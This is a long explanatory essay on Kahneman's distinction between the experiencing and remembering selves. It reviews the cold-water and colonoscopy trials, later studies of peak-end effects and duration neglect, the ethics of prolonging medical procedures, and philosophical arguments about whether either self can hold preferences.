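Another comparison in the trial better supports Kahneman's claim that people decide by what they remember. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, 45% came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. The pain patients reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they returned. However, these groups may have differed in other ways. A more anxious patient, for instance, might remember the procedure as worse and also avoid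 a second one. The researchers also did not know what each patient's doctor had advised, and many patients would not have needed another colonoscopy.

### Did the longer procedure cause more pain?

The cold-water experiment was designed so that the long trial always contained more pain than the short one. In the colonoscopy experiment, each patient had only one procedure, so the comparison is between two groups whose procedures already varied widely in length. The standard deviation of the length was about 15 minutes, and the average difference between the groups was less than one minute.

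Multiplying average pain by average duration gives a rough total of 97 units for modified care and 99 for standard care. This estimate should be close because the intensity of pain and the length of the procedure were almost uncorrelated (.01), and the product of two averages is misleading only when they are correlated. The patients in the modified group therefore had no more total pain than the others, and perhaps slightly less, and they also remembered less pain. On these figures, the trial does not show that patients remember a procedure with more total pain as less painful.

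The extra time with the instrument in place probably added a little pain for each patient who received it, even though the modified group's measured total was lower. For an individual patient, an extra minute at a pain level of 1.7 adds about two units to a total of nearly 100, and chance differences between the groups hide an increase that small. The modified group had slightly less pain even in the first few minutes, long before anyone opened the envelopes. We therefore have to infer the added pain from the trial's design rather than from the measured totals.

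The trial does support the idea that a milder ending improves the memory. The peak-end formula gives (8.1 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 5.3 for standard care and (8.0 + 1.7) ÷ 2 = 4.85 for modified care, a difference of 0.45. The patients' own ratings differed by 0.5, while average pain differed by only 0.2. The close match with the formula may be partly luck, because the margin of error around the 0.5 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

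The correlations across individual patients give the peak-end rule less support. Average pain had the highest correlation with patients' overall ratings (.56), followed by worst pain (.44) and final pain (.33). Pain in the first three minutes correlated with the ratings about as strongly as final pain did (.32). Redelmeier and colleagues do not report how well the peak and the end together predicted the ratings, so the combination might have done as well as average pain or better. Still, these correlations don't suggest that the end matters more than the beginning in explaining why one patient remembers a colonoscopy as worse than another does.

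Duration neglect is better supported. The length of the procedure correlated only .10 with the overall rating, and .01 among patients who had received no anaesthetic. Patients who judged by their average pain would still neglect duration, because an average ignores length just as the peak-end formula does.

### Later trials of a better ending

Researchers have since tried to improve the endings of other unpleasant procedures. Yen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Adding a nonpainful end to reduce pain recollection of Pap smear screening*, randomly assigned 266 women to a standard cervical smear test or one with an extra, painless step at the end. Five minutes later, the women who had the extra step recalled less pain (2.12 against 3.12 on a scale from 0 to 10). They still recalled less pain a year later, and were more willing to have another test.

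This effect is larger than the one in the colonoscopy trial, and it is easier to accept ethically because the extra step gave the women a better memory of the test without adding pain. For the same reason, their preference does not violate temporal monotonicity, and a person who cared only about total pain would have no objection to the longer test. However, women who say they are willing to be tested may not have the test. *Ameliorated Pap Tests and Cervical Cancer Screening Participation* (2025), the registry entry for a larger multicentre trial, describes a plan to study whether the modified test increases participation among women who have rarely or never had a Pap test.

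In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, Elmberg, Ekström and colleagues (2020) found no such benefit. They studied 92 adults taking a cycling test, most for suspected heart disease. At the point of greatest effort, half stopped and the other half pedalled for two more minutes at a much lower intensity. The second group finished less breathless (5.57 on a ten-point scale, against 6.53), but half an hour later the two groups remembered almost the same breathlessness (5.51 against 5.73). Peak breathlessness explained 43% of the variation in what people remembered, and adding the final rating explained nothing more.

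The result is evidence against a large effect of endings, but only weak evidence against the peak-end rule. The two groups had the same peak and differed by about one point at the end, so the rule predicts a difference of only half a point in remembered pain. Elmberg and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of one full point, and their margin of error, from −0.45 to 0.90, includes both zero and half a point.

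### The dilemma of informed consent

In 1993, Kahneman and his colleagues asked whether a doctor should add a short period of milder pain to the end of a procedure if the only benefit were a better memory of it. They thought few patients would agree to this if the doctor explained the plan beforehand. But the cold-water results imply that patients who had been through both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one. People usually regard personal experience as a better basis for consent than a description, though in this case patients would be relying on a faulty way of evaluating their experience. Kahneman and his colleagues doubted that there was a straightforward answer to which preference should have authority.

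The dilemma is partly hypothetical, because neither experiment tested it directly. It rests on the plausible assumption that patients would refuse. It also assumes that experienced patients would choose the longer procedure, which is an extrapolation from the cold-water experiment, where about a third of the students chose the shorter trial. The colonoscopy patients could not compare the two procedures, because each had only one. They had consented in writing to take part in the study, but nobody told them which group they were in or whether the doctor was doing anything unusual. The staff stayed in position during the extra minutes so that the patients would not notice. The trial therefore shows how a prolonged ending affects patients who do not know about it, and we don't know what they would have said if asked.

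In *More pain or less?*, the philosopher John Broome (1996) considers the same choice from the surgeon's side and reports that neither he nor Kahneman could bring himself to recommend the extra pain. He contrasts this with our reaction to pleasant episodes. If someone would rather a concert ended straight after the best piece, most of us would let her have the shorter concert, even though she would miss some enjoyable music. Broome suggests that we regard pain as bad in itself, whoever has it and whenever it occurs, so we think there should be less of it. We value enjoyment, he thinks, because it is good for the person who has it, which makes us more willing to accept that person's own valuation.

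This seems a good description of the intuition, but Broome himself thinks the evidence indicates that the asymmetry cannot be made coherent. The description also gives little guidance when the patient knows what she is asking for. Doctors let patients accept avoidable pain for many reasons, such as wanting to stay alert, and it is hard to see why wanting a better memory should be the one reason they must reject.

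Perrett (1999) argues in *Preferring more pain to less* that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma for doctors, even if they challenge some of our assumptions about pain. Armitage disagrees, mainly because the doctor would prolong the pain without telling the patient. He accepts that doctors need not explain everything; for example, they routinely tell patients not to eat before surgery without giving the reasons. But patients would probably care a great deal about being kept in pain for longer with no immediate medical benefit, so a doctor who says nothing deprives them of an informed choice. He also does not think the doctor can defend the practice as a harmless nudge, because a patient cannot refuse something she does not know is happening.

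Armitage also considers the doctrine of double effect, the principle that an act with a foreseen bad effect can be permissible if, among other things, the person does not intend the bad effect as a means to the good one. He thinks prolonging a procedure fails this test, because the doctor uses the extra pain to produce the better memory. This is questionable. The memory improves because the last minutes hurt *less* than the ones before, and a painless pause would presumably work at least as well, as the smear-test results suggest. The doctor can therefore regret whatever pain remains. Armitage's other point is stronger. He says the extra pain is unnecessary because there are other ways to persuade patients to come back.

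His discussion also goes beyond the 1993 dilemma, in which a better memory was the only benefit. If a less unpleasant memory brings a patient back for a colonoscopy that finds a cancer early, an extra minute of mild discomfort could spare her far more suffering later. Even someone who counted only moment-to-moment experience could then favour the longer procedure. The strength of this argument depends on how many more patients return after the longer procedure, and the colonoscopy trial gives only weak evidence of an increase.

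Sometimes a doctor can avoid the dilemma. Kahneman and his co-authors suggested in 1993 that a painkiller that works gradually might leave a better memory than one that stops the pain abruptly, and Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors be especially gentle at the end of a procedure. If only a longer procedure would improve the memory, the doctor could offer to take the instrument out now or leave it still for a minute or two, and explain that some patients find the longer procedure less unpleasant to remember. Armitage points out that this explanation might weaken the effect, as explaining a placebo can. The colonoscopy trial could not test this, because it depended on patients not knowing.

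## How far the findings reach beyond short painful episodes

The cold-water trials lasted ninety seconds at most, and the longest colonoscopies took a little over an hour. The difference between the two selves matters far more if people judge working days, holidays and marriages from memory in the same way. Researchers have studied longer episodes less, but their results help to separate the laboratory findings that generalize from those that depend on how the experimenters asked their questions.

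### The peak-end average and the plain average

The widest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, which pooled 174 effect sizes from earlier studies. Each effect size measures how closely people's verdicts on an experience follow some feature of it. The verdicts correlated .58 with the peak and the end (margin of error .49 to .66), and this held up across the conditions the researchers compared. The first moment, the mildest moment, the trend and the amount of variation had weaker effects, and duration had essentially none.

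A correlation of .58 means that the two-number formula accounts for about a third of the variance in people's judgments. That is respectable for such a simple formula, but it explained far more of the variance when people judged short series of numbers on a page.

Alaybek and colleagues also found that the average feeling during an experience predicted people's later judgments of it about as well as the peak and the end did. The peak and the end could predict these judgments because memory keeps those two moments and discards the rest, but they would predict them about as well if people had a fair sense of how the whole experience felt.

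The peak-end formula and the plain average are hard to tell apart because they often give the same number. If discomfort stays constant, the peak, the end and the average are all equal. If it falls steadily from a to b, the peak is a and the end is b, so both formulas give (a + b)/2. If it rises steadily from a to b, the peak and the end are both b, so the peak-end average is higher than the plain average by half the rise. Discomfort that climbs steadily from 2 to 8 scores 8 by the peak-end formula and 5 by the plain average. The dental patient's visit, with its mild beginning and milder end, scores 3.5 by the peak-end formula and 3.4 by the plain average.

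When two episodes last equally long, the one with the higher average discomfort also has the higher total. A person whose memory follows the average will therefore usually rank two half-hour dental visits in the same order as the sum of her ratings would, so it doesn't matter which self we believe. The rankings can differ when the lengths do. Counted by the minute, three hours at a steady 3 add up to 540 units of discomfort and ten minutes at a steady 7 add up to 70, yet the average and the peak-end rule both rate the ten minutes as much worse. The pooled results therefore weaken the idea that a few striking moments badly distort memory, but not the evidence for duration neglect.

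How much the feeling fluctuates should matter too, since the peak of a steady experience is the same as its average. Gavaruzzi, Lotto and Rumiati (2010), in *Recalling pain experienced during a colonoscopy*, asked 90 patients how much pain they expected, then asked every sixty seconds how much they felt, and later asked how much they had felt overall. The variability of a patient's pain predicted the gap between recalled pain and average pain. The patient's expectations also predicted the gap, and the analysis suggested that they did so through variability. Because the study was correlational, it cannot establish that calmer expectations would produce more accurate memories.

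### When people do count duration

Duration neglect has exceptions, some of them large. In *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* (2000), Ariely and Loewenstein proposed two reasons why people might ignore an experience's duration when they rate it but still care about it when they make decisions.

One reason length may have little effect on ratings is the purpose they ordinarily serve. If a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, she probably wants to know whether to go herself. You would mislead her if you said "wonderful" because you had spent two weeks there and each day was slightly better than average, or "awful" because you had only one spectacular day. The other reason is that people rate things against others of the same kind, such as a two-week holiday against other holidays or a morning's commute against other commutes, so much of the effect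 of length cancels out before they pick a number.

Ariely and Loewenstein half-jokingly imagine someone who expects to live to ninety and insists on multiplying by duration when rating today on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the scale must also have room for a perfect life, a perfect day could score no more than about 0.003.

They tested their proposal with 27 unpleasant sounds, all resembling the high-pitched tone of a broadcast warning. The sounds lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. Some stayed at the same volume, and others grew louder or quieter. Four groups of students heard the same sounds. One group rated how annoying each sound was. Another named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. A third rated each sound against a standard one they had already heard eight times, and the last group chose between each sound and the standard. Students in the payment and choice groups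 believed they would have to hear more sounds depending on their answers, but the experimenters did not make them.

The table gives the weight of each feature in the students' judgements. A weight of .30 means that when the feature changes by one standard deviation, the judgement changes by .30 of a standard deviation, with the other two features held constant.

| How students judged each sound | Peak | End | Duration |
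|---|---|---|---|
| Rating it on its own | .44 | .39 | .12 |
| Naming a price for hearing it again | .42 | .21 | .33 |
| Rating it against a standard sound | .49 | .30 | .27 |
| Choosing between it and the standard | .36 | .35 | .30 |

Duration counted for little only when students rated each sound on its own, the method most earlier studies had used. Adding either a decision or a standard of comparison more than doubled its weight, but adding both raised it no further on this measure. The contrast between the first row and the others is clear, but the exact weights depend on the range of lengths and loudnesses the experimenters chose, so they do not measure how much people care about time in general.

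Better wording would probably not have closed the gap. Ariely and Loewenstein asked 30 participants whether they would have answered differently if the question had said "total" instead of "overall", and 28 said no. People may not have a usable idea of total annoyance, just as they would struggle to say how windy a morning was in total.

In their joint comment, Ariely and colleagues disagree about what these experiments prove. Kahneman says the design practically ruled out duration neglect from the start, because anyone who hears 27 similar sounds in three lengths will notice length. Life, he says, is "not structured as a factorial design". People do not normally meet every combination of loudness and length one after another. They have an experience, form an opinion of it and later act on the opinion. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that earlier experiments with the same kind of design found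 much weaker effects of duration. The students in their own first group heard all 27 sounds and still gave length little weight, so the design alone cannot explain why the other groups gave it so much more.

Kahneman also cites something close to a real decision. About a month after their colonoscopies, 89 patients from the 1996 study said whether they would prefer another colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray. The correlation between their preference and the length of the first procedure was .01. But the peak and end of the pain also explained less than 4% of the variation in these preferences, so the answers had little to do with any of these features. Ariely and Loewenstein consulted four experts, who thought that the length of one colonoscopy does not predict the length of the patient's next. If the experts are right, patients make no mistake by ignoring the first procedure's length when they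 choose.

Kahneman is probably right about most one-off experiences, such as a first colonoscopy, where a person has nothing to compare the length with, but familiar experiences are different. *Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (Morewedge, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) proposes that people ignore duration when they judge something in isolation because they have nothing to compare it with, and that familiarity can supply the comparison. A commuter who knows that her journey normally takes forty minutes will think an hour and ten minutes is bad without an experimenter giving her a standard. This would explain why the joint comment's three authors all accept commuting as an exception.

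People can even give duration too much weight. In four experiments and a field study, Yeung and Soman (2007), in *The Duration Heuristic*, found that consumers tended to judge services by their length instead of their content. This was most likely when length was easier to assess than the service's other features and when people considered it in relation to the price. For example, a client may find it easier to tell how long a consultation lasted than whether the advice was good.

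People who take duration into account may still add up their experience incorrectly. If total utility is the standard, an extra ten seconds should matter more the worse each second is, because duration multiplies intensity. Ariely and Loewenstein describe experiments by Schreiber and Kahneman in which people rated longer unpleasant noises as worse, but by an amount that did not depend on how unpleasant the noises were. Someone who judged electric shocks this way would be as keen to shorten a 10-volt shock as a 110-volt one.

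### Whether endings count because they are endings

In the sound experiments, students also preferred sounds that grew quieter towards the end to sounds that grew louder. Unlike the effect of duration, this preference did not depend much on how the experimenters asked. It held under all four methods, though it was somewhat weaker when students named a price.

However, the same data also support a different description. Ariely and Loewenstein repeated their analysis using each sound's average loudness and final slope instead of its peak and end, and the new formula fitted almost exactly as well. Average loudness had a weight of between .54 and .70, and final slope between .15 and .24. On this reading, students responded mostly to a sound's overall loudness and, to a lesser extent, to whether it was getting better toward the end.

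Researchers who re-examined the end effect in 2016 reproduced the results usually taken as evidence for it, but also found evidence that other processes were responsible. They argued that the last moments of an experience do not carry extra weight simply because they come last. This fits Fredrickson's earlier finding that a last conversation influenced how people judged a relationship only when they believed the relationship was over. It also fits the cycling trial, in which an easier finish barely changed the memory of breathlessness.

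The critics observed the same preferences, so this criticism mainly affects predictions about new cases. If endings had a fixed weight, a doctor, a teacher or a hotel could improve anyone's memory of an experience by improving its last few minutes. But if the effect depends on something that often accompanies endings, such as relief or a sense that the matter is settled, a pleasant ending without it may do little.

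### Days, weeks and holidays

To compare experience with memory over a month, researchers need a record of how people felt during it. They usually get one by experience sampling, in which a phone or small computer prompts people at intervals to report how they feel at that moment. At the end of the month, the same people answer questions about the month as a whole.

In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) tested whether the peak-end rule, which came mostly from laboratory research, also describes how people judge their well-being in everyday life. They analysed four samples with a total of 1,889 people and 131,575 momentary reports, or about 70 per person. Peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence on later judgements, but that influence varied with whether the question was global or more specific, and with whether the researchers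 defined the peak and the end as single moments, days or weeks.

The second of these conditions exposes a gap in the rule, because the original theory doesn't specify the unit of time for measuring the peak. Suppose a woman has a dreadful Tuesday afternoon in an otherwise pleasant month. If the peak is her worst moment, it is very bad. If it is her worst day, the pleasant morning softens it, and if it is her worst week, the afternoon has almost no effect. The choice of unit hardly arises in a colonoscopy study with a rating every minute, but over a month it can change what the rule predicts.

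Scharbert and colleagues see their results as a hint that researchers could reduce the influence of peaks and ends by asking better questions. That is encouraging for survey designers, but it complicates the idea that the remembering self has already scored the month, because the score seems to depend partly on who asks and how. Still, these results are the best evidence that the laboratory pattern extends to ordinary weeks, and they come from far larger samples than the early experiments used.

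After longer delays, people's beliefs about what an experience must have been like also influence how they remember it. Read and Loewenstein (1999), in *Enduring Pain for Money*, reviewed studies in which patients rated their pain and later recalled how bad it had been. The two reports were usually similar, with no consistent drift in either direction. This may not mean that patients remembered the pain accurately, because, as Read and Loewenstein point out, they may have remembered the number they gave instead. They may also have relied on general beliefs. In one of the studies cited, women who had never given birth rated labour pain at the same level as women who had. In another, women's daily records showed little or no increase in distress around menstruation, but the women later remembered an increase, as popular belief would predict.

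Kahneman and Riis mention a similar split between groups. Japanese-American students reported lower well-being than white American students when they looked back, but the two groups reported equal well-being from moment to moment. The peak-end rule does not obviously explain this. A more natural explanation is that the groups had different ideas of how people ought to describe their lives, which would mean they differed in evaluation rather than experience.

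Read and Loewenstein tested how memory affects a decision after a week. Volunteers held a hand in ice water while either concentrating on the sensation or distracting themselves. Then, straight away or a week later, they decided how much more of the pain they would accept for various sums of money. The distracted volunteers would accept less pain than those who had concentrated when asked straight away, but more when asked a week later. Read and Loewenstein had predicted this reversal because they thought distraction leaves people with the distress of pain, which is vivid at the time but soon forgotten, while concentration leaves them with information about the sensation, which lasts.

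Some volunteers only read a description of the procedure. They expected about as much pain as those who went through it reported, yet were willing to accept more of it for money. This is a problem for any account on which people's pain ratings alone guide their choices. Something about having gone through the pain, beyond how people rate it, seems to make them more reluctant to repeat it.

The evidence for Kahneman's view is better for pleasant experiences. Kahneman and Riis summarise a 2003 study of people's holidays by Wirtz and three colleagues. The enjoyment people recalled differed substantially from the enjoyment they had reported during the holiday, and only the recalled enjoyment predicted whether they wanted to repeat it. The colonoscopy trial found a similar pattern in who came back.

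The evidence does not quite establish that memory caused the wish to go back. People recalled the holiday and expressed the wish after it was over, when they may already have been talking about returning, and someone who wants to return has a reason to remember the good parts. Expressing a wish also takes less commitment than booking a trip. Still, the result is what we should expect if people consult their memories when they plan.

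Recalled enjoyment may also include things that phone prompts would miss. Ariely and colleagues agree that the most important feature of many experiences may be whatever gave them meaning, and offer the example "that was the trip when I proposed to my wife." A man who remembers a rainy, quarrelsome week that way may remember the rain but think it matters less than the proposal. If so, some or all of the gap between his memory and his ratings at the time comes from a difference in what he is judging rather than from error.

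### Whole lives

In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people to rate whole lives that ended in different ways. In three studies, participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film actor who died in a car crash at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it continued for some moderately bad years than when it ended without them. The researchers called this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian novelist who survived the Soviet labour camps and lived to old age.

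Both effects violate temporal monotonicity. In an invented example, the wonderful life has thirty years scored 9 each, for a total of 270. Five more years at 4 raise the total to 290, but the average falls from 9 to about 8.3 and the peak-end score falls from 9 to 6.5. The same arithmetic with negative scores explains the Solzhenitsyn effect, because five more years at −4 make the total worse but the average better.

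Diener and colleagues also placed the moderate years in the middle of the life, which helps distinguish a plain average from a peak-end score. The average drops to 8.3 wherever the five years fall, but the peak-end score doesn't change if they fall in the middle, because the best year and the last year both remain at 9. In the studies, moderate years had a weaker effect in the middle than at the end. A plain average therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and people seem to give extra weight to the ending when they judge a life from outside.

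However, the participants were judging lives they had not lived. They had no feelings of their own to recall or forget, so we can learn more from their ratings about how people evaluate a biography than about how memory works. A reader may reasonably think that a slow decline spoils a life or that a late recovery redeems it. It is also not obvious that "quality of life" should increase with length. A reader who takes it to mean how good each year was on average can rate the shorter life higher and still accept that the longer one contained more happiness.

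People cannot rate their own lives this way, because nobody can look back on their life after it has ended. A woman of fifty who reviews her life can remember a peak, but the latest part of her life is only the present, which will be different next year. Scharbert and colleagues came closer than Diener and colleagues to studying whether her current circumstances dominate her judgment, but an experience-sampling study that lasts for weeks can answer only a small part of that question.

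The James Dean effect also concerns ratings, and people's decisions may contradict their ratings. A participant who rates the short, brilliant life higher would presumably still accept five mildly pleasant years if a doctor offered them, just as the students in the cold-water experiment would presumably have accepted the towel. Few people would think that she had changed her mind about which life was better.

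## Whether a self in this sense can hold a preference

The cold-water experiment involves three preferences between more pain and less, and discussions of it often fail to distinguish them. One minute into the long trial, a student would presumably rather get a towel than spend another thirty seconds in the water. Seven minutes after the second trial, about two-thirds of the students chose to repeat the long one. Kahneman writes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that if the experimenter had described the two trials and asked which they wanted, they "would certainly have selected the short option."

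| | When the student has it | What he compares | What he goes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for a towel | At second 60, with his hand in the water | The next half-minute in the water or out of it | How the water feels, and what he expects of a towel |
| Choice to repeat a trial | Seven minutes after the second trial | Two whole episodes | His memory of each |
| Choice from a description | At any time, even if he has had neither trial | Two whole episodes | Their stated lengths and temperatures |

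Kahneman and colleagues observed only the choice to repeat. The other two are guesses about these students, though good ones.

If each preference needs a holder, the wish for a towel most naturally belongs to the experiencing self and the choice to repeat a trial belongs to the remembering self. A choice made from a description fits neither, because a student reading about the trials is not in pain and may have no memory of them. Kahneman explains the mismatch by saying that "We believe that duration is important, but our memory tells us it is not." He assigns the belief to System 2, his name for slow, deliberate thinking, and the neglect of duration to System 1, his name for fast, automatic thinking. He also says that the two selves do not correspond to the two systems. So on his own account, when a person chooses from a description, the value he applies, that pain should be short, comes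 from neither self.

### Whether the description reveals the real preference

*Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) gives some reason for caution about treating the student's choice from a description as the real preference and the choice to repeat as a slip, because Kahneman's own view of "true" preferences changed. In 1979, Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who depart from the standard theory of rational choice would normally correct themselves if they could. Kahneman later rejected the economist Charles Plott's similar argument that people discover consistent preferences through practice. Later still, he endorsed policies meant to help people act on their true preferences. Sugden debated with him by email whether these positions were consistent.

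The same tension exists inside *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Kahneman discusses problems in which two equivalent descriptions lead people to opposite choices, and concludes that in such cases people have no underlying preference for the wording to distort. A written account of two cold-water trials is also a wording. But Kahneman thinks some descriptions are better than others. For example, drivers judge fuel savings more accurately from gallons per mile than from miles per gallon. A side-by-side description of the trials is similarly better because it makes the extra thirty seconds hard to overlook. It is worse in that the reader doesn't feel the cold, and Read and Loewenstein's volunteers who only read about ice water were more willing to accept it than those who had tried it.

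A full description does not guarantee a good choice by Kahneman's standard either. Years before the cold-water study, he imagined someone getting one equally painful injection every day. He says most people would pay more to cut the remaining injections from 6 to 4 than from 20 to 18, although each cut spares them two injections. He never collected data, because he thought the answer was obvious. He calls this a mistake, and the person making it can see every relevant number. So the choice from a description deserves respect only insofar as it uses facts that the student's memory left out.

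### The argument that only the remembering self prefers anything

Kahneman writes that the experiencing self "does not have a voice" and that the remembering self makes the decisions. It takes little more to reach the stronger conclusion that the experiencing self has no preferences at all:

1. A preference compares options and guides the choice between them.
2. The experiencing self exists for about three seconds at a time, which is too short to compare one episode with another.
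3. Only the remembering self makes choices.
4. So the experiencing self can suffer, but it cannot prefer.

If this is right, participants in the cold-water experiment have only one preference, so there is no clash between two sets of preferences. They prefer the long trial, but they form that preference without taking some of their pain into account.

Premise 1 is reasonable for preferences between whole episodes, since nobody can prefer the long trial to the short one without having both in mind. But much ordinary wanting is simpler. The student with his hand in the water wants the pain to stop, and this already involves comparing keeping his hand in with taking it out.

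It is less clear that the wish guides his choice. The students could have pulled their hands out at any time, and none did. But a smoker who resists a cigarette still wants one, so "guides choice" should probably mean that the wish would prevail if no stronger motive opposed it. Here the opposing motive was presumably the student's agreement to take part. That motive belongs to neither self as Kahneman defines them. The student was not scoring a past episode when he kept his hand in the water, and his feelings at that moment gave him a reason to take it out.

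Premise 2 relies on the estimate that the psychological present lasts up to three seconds, from which Kahneman and Riis conclude that the experiencing self "barely has time to exist." But the length of the present does not limit how long a wish can last. A student may spend thirty seconds wanting to take his hand out. One can describe him as ten short-lived selves who happen to have the same wish, or as one student who has it the whole time, and there seems to be little reason to prefer the first description.

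If three seconds is too short to hold a preference, the remembering self has none either, because a person compares two remembered trials in a present moment that is just as short as a moment of pain. Nobody would then have any preferences. A defender could reply that the remembering self keeps its scores from one moment to the next, whereas a feeling disappears. This is true, but it is a fact about what memory stores, and the student who stored the score is the same one who felt the cold.

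Premise 3 goes further than the evidence. The cold-water trials, the colonoscopies and the holiday study all concern decisions about whether to repeat something, for which memory is an obvious thing to consult. But people also make other kinds of choice. Ian Pollock (2012), a contributor to the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking, gives the example of eating snacks against one's better judgement, which he describes as a triumph of the experiencing self over the remembering self. Kahneman asks readers to imagine an operation during which they will stay conscious, scream in pain and beg the surgeon to stop, after which a drug will erase the memory. The patient on the table surely prefers stopping to continuing, and does the only thing available to make it stop.

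Kahneman's claim that the experiencing self has no voice also conflicts with his description of his own method. During each cold-water trial the students continuously reported their pain, and he calls this record "a direct communication from their experiencing self". He must mean that people tend to ignore such reports when they choose, which is compatible with their having wishes during the experience.

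Part of the trouble comes from Kahneman's remark in his TED talk, quoted in Bobulate's *The riddle of experience versus memory*, that "we choose between memories of experiences." A student who picks the long trial gets ninety seconds of cold water. He uses his memory as evidence about the options, and nothing suggests he wants the memory for its own sake. The findings support the claim that people often use their memories to choose, but it does not follow that a separate self does the choosing.

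The argument still supports a narrower conclusion. How the water feels at second 60 is not enough to rank a sixty-second trial against a ninety-second one. Someone has to consider the two episodes together, by remembering them, reading about them or adding up ratings.

### The wish for the present to continue or stop

Kahneman and Riis attribute a minimal preference to the experiencing self. They wanted a single scale for headaches, pangs of guilt and beautiful music, and accepted that people may struggle to compare the intensities of such different feelings. People can more easily say whether a moment is good or bad. Kahneman and Riis connect this judgment to the constant choice humans and other animals face between approaching and avoiding things. They therefore suggest asking people whether they feel impatient for their current situation to end or would prefer it to continue.

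People can say whether they want to continue or stop what they are doing without judging the whole episode, and researchers can collect these answers at random moments and average them. Kahneman proposes that an imaginary woman called Helen was happy in March if she spent most of her time on activities she would rather continue than stop, little time in situations she wished to escape, and not too much in a neutral state. Suppose her phone prompts her 100 times at random that month, and we score each answer as +1 for continuing, −1 for stopping and 0 for not caring. If she answers "continue" 60 times, "stop" 15 times and "don't care" 25 times, her average is (60 − 15) ÷ 100, or 0.45. More prompts fall during long activities than short ones, so the average accounts for duration without anyone having to remember it.

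One advantage of this measure is its breadth. Kahneman and Riis say it applies equally well to sensory pleasure, boredom, pain and absorption in a task. A painter absorbed in her work may not report feeling pleasure, but she would resent an interruption.

The result depends on the period over which researchers take the average, though. If we average only over the time the student's hand is in the water, he wants to stop throughout both trials, so both score −1 and duration has no more effect than it does under the peak-end rule. The scores differ only if we average both trials over the same period, such as the ten minutes from the start of each. If the student is content once he has the towel, the short trial then scores (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8 and the long one (8.5 − 1.5) ÷ 10 = 0.7. Kahneman and Riis recommend averaging over long periods, which mostly avoids the problem.

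Another flaw they admit is that people's answers reflect what they expect to happen next as well as how they feel now. Kahneman remembers crying as a small boy when his mother took him away from his toys to go to the park, and crying again when she took him away from the swings. He takes this to mean he was enjoying himself in both places, which seems right, but we can't tell from his tears which he enjoyed more. Similarly, a student with his hand in cold water wants to stop if he expects a towel. If he expected the experimenter to move his hand to a bucket of ice, he would want to stay where he was, although his hand would hurt just as much.

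This flaw makes it hard to credit the experiencing self with preferences of its own. The student's wish to stop counts as a preference because it compares the present with an alternative, but the student knows about that alternative from memory and expectation. Without memory and expectation, the student has only the feeling of how bad the water is, which is moment utility, not a preference.

The available data suggest the flaw is large. Kahneman and Riis report a study of 1,018 working women in Texas, who divided the previous day into episodes and rated their feelings in each. The women were at least slightly impatient for the current episode to end 55% of the time, but reported negative feelings such as anger, frustration or depression only 34% of the time. For at least a fifth of their time, then, they were impatient without reporting any of those feelings. Some may have been bored or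 tired, and others may have been having a good afternoon while looking forward to the evening.

These women were also answering from memory, a day later. Kahneman and Riis defend the method by noting that its results closely match those of studies that prompt people in the moment. They also hope that researchers can eventually do without questions, since one measure of the brain's electrical activity tracks the relative strength of people's tendencies to approach and avoid. Such a reading would still be evidence about a momentary wish, and it would leave open what the wish is compared with.

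An observer computes Helen's average of 0.45, just as an observer computes total utility, and uses it to rank March against April. Helen herself never wished for that average. The measure shows that people have many preferences in the moment, all about their present situation, but not that the experiencing self prefers the short trial to the long one. The long trial contains more seconds in which the student wants to get out, but someone still has to judge that this makes it worse.

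### Two selves or two measurements

There may not really be two selves. In his book, Kahneman introduces them as a way of thinking he finds helpful, and uses them to describe a doctor's choice between reducing pain and reducing the memory of it as "a conflict of interests between two selves". He is more explicit about the two systems, which he calls fictitious characters that do not exist in the brain or anywhere else. "System 1 does X", he explains, is a shortcut for "X occurs automatically." When he lists his main distinctions at the end of the book, he calls the systems and the perfectly rational agents of economic theory "fictitious", but not the selves.

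Sentences about the two selves can be translated into sentences about one person in the same way. "The remembering self chose the long trial" becomes "The student chose the long trial because he remembered it as less unpleasant." "The long trial was worse for the experiencing self" becomes "The student was in pain for longer." Both translations seem complete. The phrase "conflict of interests" is harder to translate, because it implies two parties with separate claims, and the translated sentences mention only one student.

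Kahneman's statements elsewhere support both readings. In an interview that the blog post *daniel kahneman* (2017) reproduces, he describes asking people about their lives as "another way of measuring well-being", and calls the result "an act of memory and construction". That sounds like two measurements of one person. But when he discusses the imaginary operation, he says that he pities his suffering self no more than he would pity a stranger in pain. He adds that he is his remembering self and that the experiencing self is "like a stranger to me", though he admits that this may seem odd. These remarks describe how he feels about his own future pain, and a person can feel detached from pain that will still be his.

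Read doubts that the experiencing and remembering selves can be cleanly separated. Remembering a symphony and looking forward to one both happen in experienced moments, so he says the self that anticipates is also an experiencing self. On this view, the dental patient is still experiencing when she looks back on her filling that evening and judges it.

One reader of Pollock's post remarked that Kahneman does not believe in two selves, and another asked whether we should also add a forethoughtful self and an introspective one. Pollock replied to the first that he was more willing than Kahneman to take the talk of two selves literally, because the ethical conflict between them might be real. He mentioned a similar conflict between a planning self and a self that gives in to temptation. But a real conflict doesn't require separate selves, since one woman can want both to finish a report and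 to go to bed.

The operation Kahneman imagines is the hardest case for the view that there is only one person, because the patient on the table plainly objects to what she agreed to. Yet the two-selves vocabulary does not fit it well, since she was looking forward when she agreed, not remembering, and afterwards she will remember nothing. The conflict is between what the same person wanted on Monday, when she agreed, and what she wants on Tuesday, during the operation.

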